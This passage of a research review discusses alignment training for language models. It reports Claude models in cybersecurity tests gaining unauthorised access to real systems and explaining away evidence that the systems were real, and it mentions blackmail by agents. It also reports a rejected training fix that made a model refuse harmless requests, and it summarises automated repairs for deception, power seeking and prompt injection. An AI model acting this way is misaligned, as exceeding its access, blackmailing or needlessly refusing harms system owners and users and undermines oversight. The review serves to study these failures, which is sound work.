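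More serious failures occurred by accident in four incidents, when Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to real systems because the testing partner had left the internet connected. Anthropic says in its assessment that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems were real.

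Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced it on a held-out evaluation. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These incidents show that fixing one cause of harmful action by agents leaves others in place. The earlier repair was not necessarily superficial, because recklessness in pursuit of a task may have a different cause from blackmail.

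### Targeted fixes that carried over

The results of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) seem more hopeful. The study used AI agents to look for ways to repair ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

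Three to five tests measured each failure. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If training raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, it closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero.

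For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In three-turn conversations, the chosen method lowered the average rating for deception from 7.5 to 5.7 and for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) from 8.7 to 2.1. The methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

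The best method against deception resembles a controlled contrast, although it used supervised fine-tuning. It trained the model on pairs of passages that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting every statement. This method closed 82% of the gap on the tests it was chosen for.

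Chen and colleagues also let the agents use preference pairs. About 28% of the 1,601 proposed methods used DPO or something similar, including 95% of those for power seeking. The agents working on concealing uncertainty switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference training midway because it scored better. This is some evidence that training on pairs can fix a known failure in cases outside the original tests, but the held-out test for power seeking consisted of unused games from a collection the agents were optimising for. None of the main comparisons used a separate reward model trained on pairs.

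Each winning score is the best of roughly 150, so it is probably too high. The researchers also used the held-out test to choose which leading method to put through Petri and try on larger models, so Petri is the cleaner test of generalisation. Their check on general abilities could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, and instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods. They did not test whether the repairs last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

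In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced this score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title fits the evidence better.

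### Do the two studies conflict?

Chen and colleagues' tests and Anthropic's wider assessment mostly measure different things. Chen and colleagues required each held-out test to involve the same mechanism as the tests the agents optimised for. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a repair for one did not have to help with the other. The Petri scenarios also stayed within the same mechanism. Their results therefore show that a repair can work on new cases of the same failure, such as other overlooked allergies. Anthropic's wider assessment measured whether a repair also changes other kinds of misconduct.

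Where the studies do overlap, they agree. Training towards one narrow measure failed to generalise here, as it had for Anthropic. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test for prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. On the first of these, the trained model did worse than before. Three teams that each optimised for a single test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) also produced winners with almost no average benefit on other tests.

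Anthropic's first attempt hardly worked even on scenarios like its training data, while the automated researchers succeeded on all ten failures. But the automated researchers could discard about 150 attempts per failure, and Anthropic's later attempts with similar scenarios also succeeded on the original tests. Most of the ten failures also show up in a short exchange, whereas blackmail requires an agent to read a situation and choose a plan.

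### Variety, distance and reasons

Varied training data could explain why fixing one failure sometimes fixes others. The single-test experiments are good evidence that variety matters, but they varied the tests used to select a method, not the training examples. Anthropic's experiment with unused tools varied the training data, and the effect was small. The number of training examples seems to matter less. For most of the ten failures, methods with more examples scored no better, though those methods also differed in other ways.

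The training data's distance from the test is a weaker explanation. The advice data looked nothing like the honeypots and worked very well, but equally distant advice had almost no effect without the final rewriting. Distance mainly makes a good result more informative because, as with a grouped held-out test, the model can't have passed by memorising similar scenarios.

Anthropic's experiments give the most support to including stated reasons in the training responses. Adding reasoning about values to the responses cut misbehaviour from 15% to about 3% while the kind of scenario stayed the same. However, the instruction that produced the reasons also favoured openness and deference to people, and the rewritten advice may have been better in several ways. No experiment removed only the reasons while keeping the decisions and recommendations fixed. The method that reduced deception worked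 without any discussion of values, so a fix can evidently extend to new cases of the same failure without stated reasons. Reasons may matter more when a new situation calls for a different action from any in the training data.

The training method matters too. In a side experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning but let them construct almost any data they liked, and the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. The best result rose to 18.7% when the agents could also pull the model's word probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restriction on the method. These figures come from single runs and from the tests the agents were optimising for, so they don't show whether the improvements generalise.

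A repair can also seem broad because the model has become more cautious. When agents worked on all ten failures together in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. Without the check on refusals, the bottom row of the opening table would have looked like the row above it.

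### An equivalent experiment with preference pairs

Most of Anthropic's comparisons used supervised fine-tuning on its own models and its own tests, so the results may not hold for a reward model trained on pairs. The developer of the medical assistant could run an equivalent experiment on overlooked details by building eight sets of 400 pairs, one for each combination of these choices:

- **Distance:** In the near sets, a patient mentions an allergy and later asks about a drug. In the distant sets, a ward manager asks how to stop details getting lost between shifts.
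- **Reasons:** The answers either give only a recommendation or also explain it.
- **Variety:** The pairs cover 400 different questions, or 40 questions in ten wordings each.

Explanations need more care in preference data than in supervised fine-tuning, where a model that imitates reasoned answers also learns to give reasons. If only the chosen responses contain an explanation, the reward model can learn to reward the presence of one regardless of its content. The rejected responses therefore need explanations of similar length that sound plausible but support the wrong recommendation.

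The developer would train several reward models on each set with different random seeds, and test them on pairs for each column of the opening table. The developer should also run these tests on the existing reward model, since it may score these cases wrongly, as Anthropic's preference model apparently did. The developer would then train a policy with each new reward model, using the same reinforcement learning prompts so that only the reward differs. DPO would need a separate comparison, because changing its pairs also changes the prompts the policy trains on.

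If the near sets reduce only overlooked allergies, while the distant sets with reasons also reduce other overlooked details without increasing hedging, the result would match the pattern Anthropic found, but with preference pairs.
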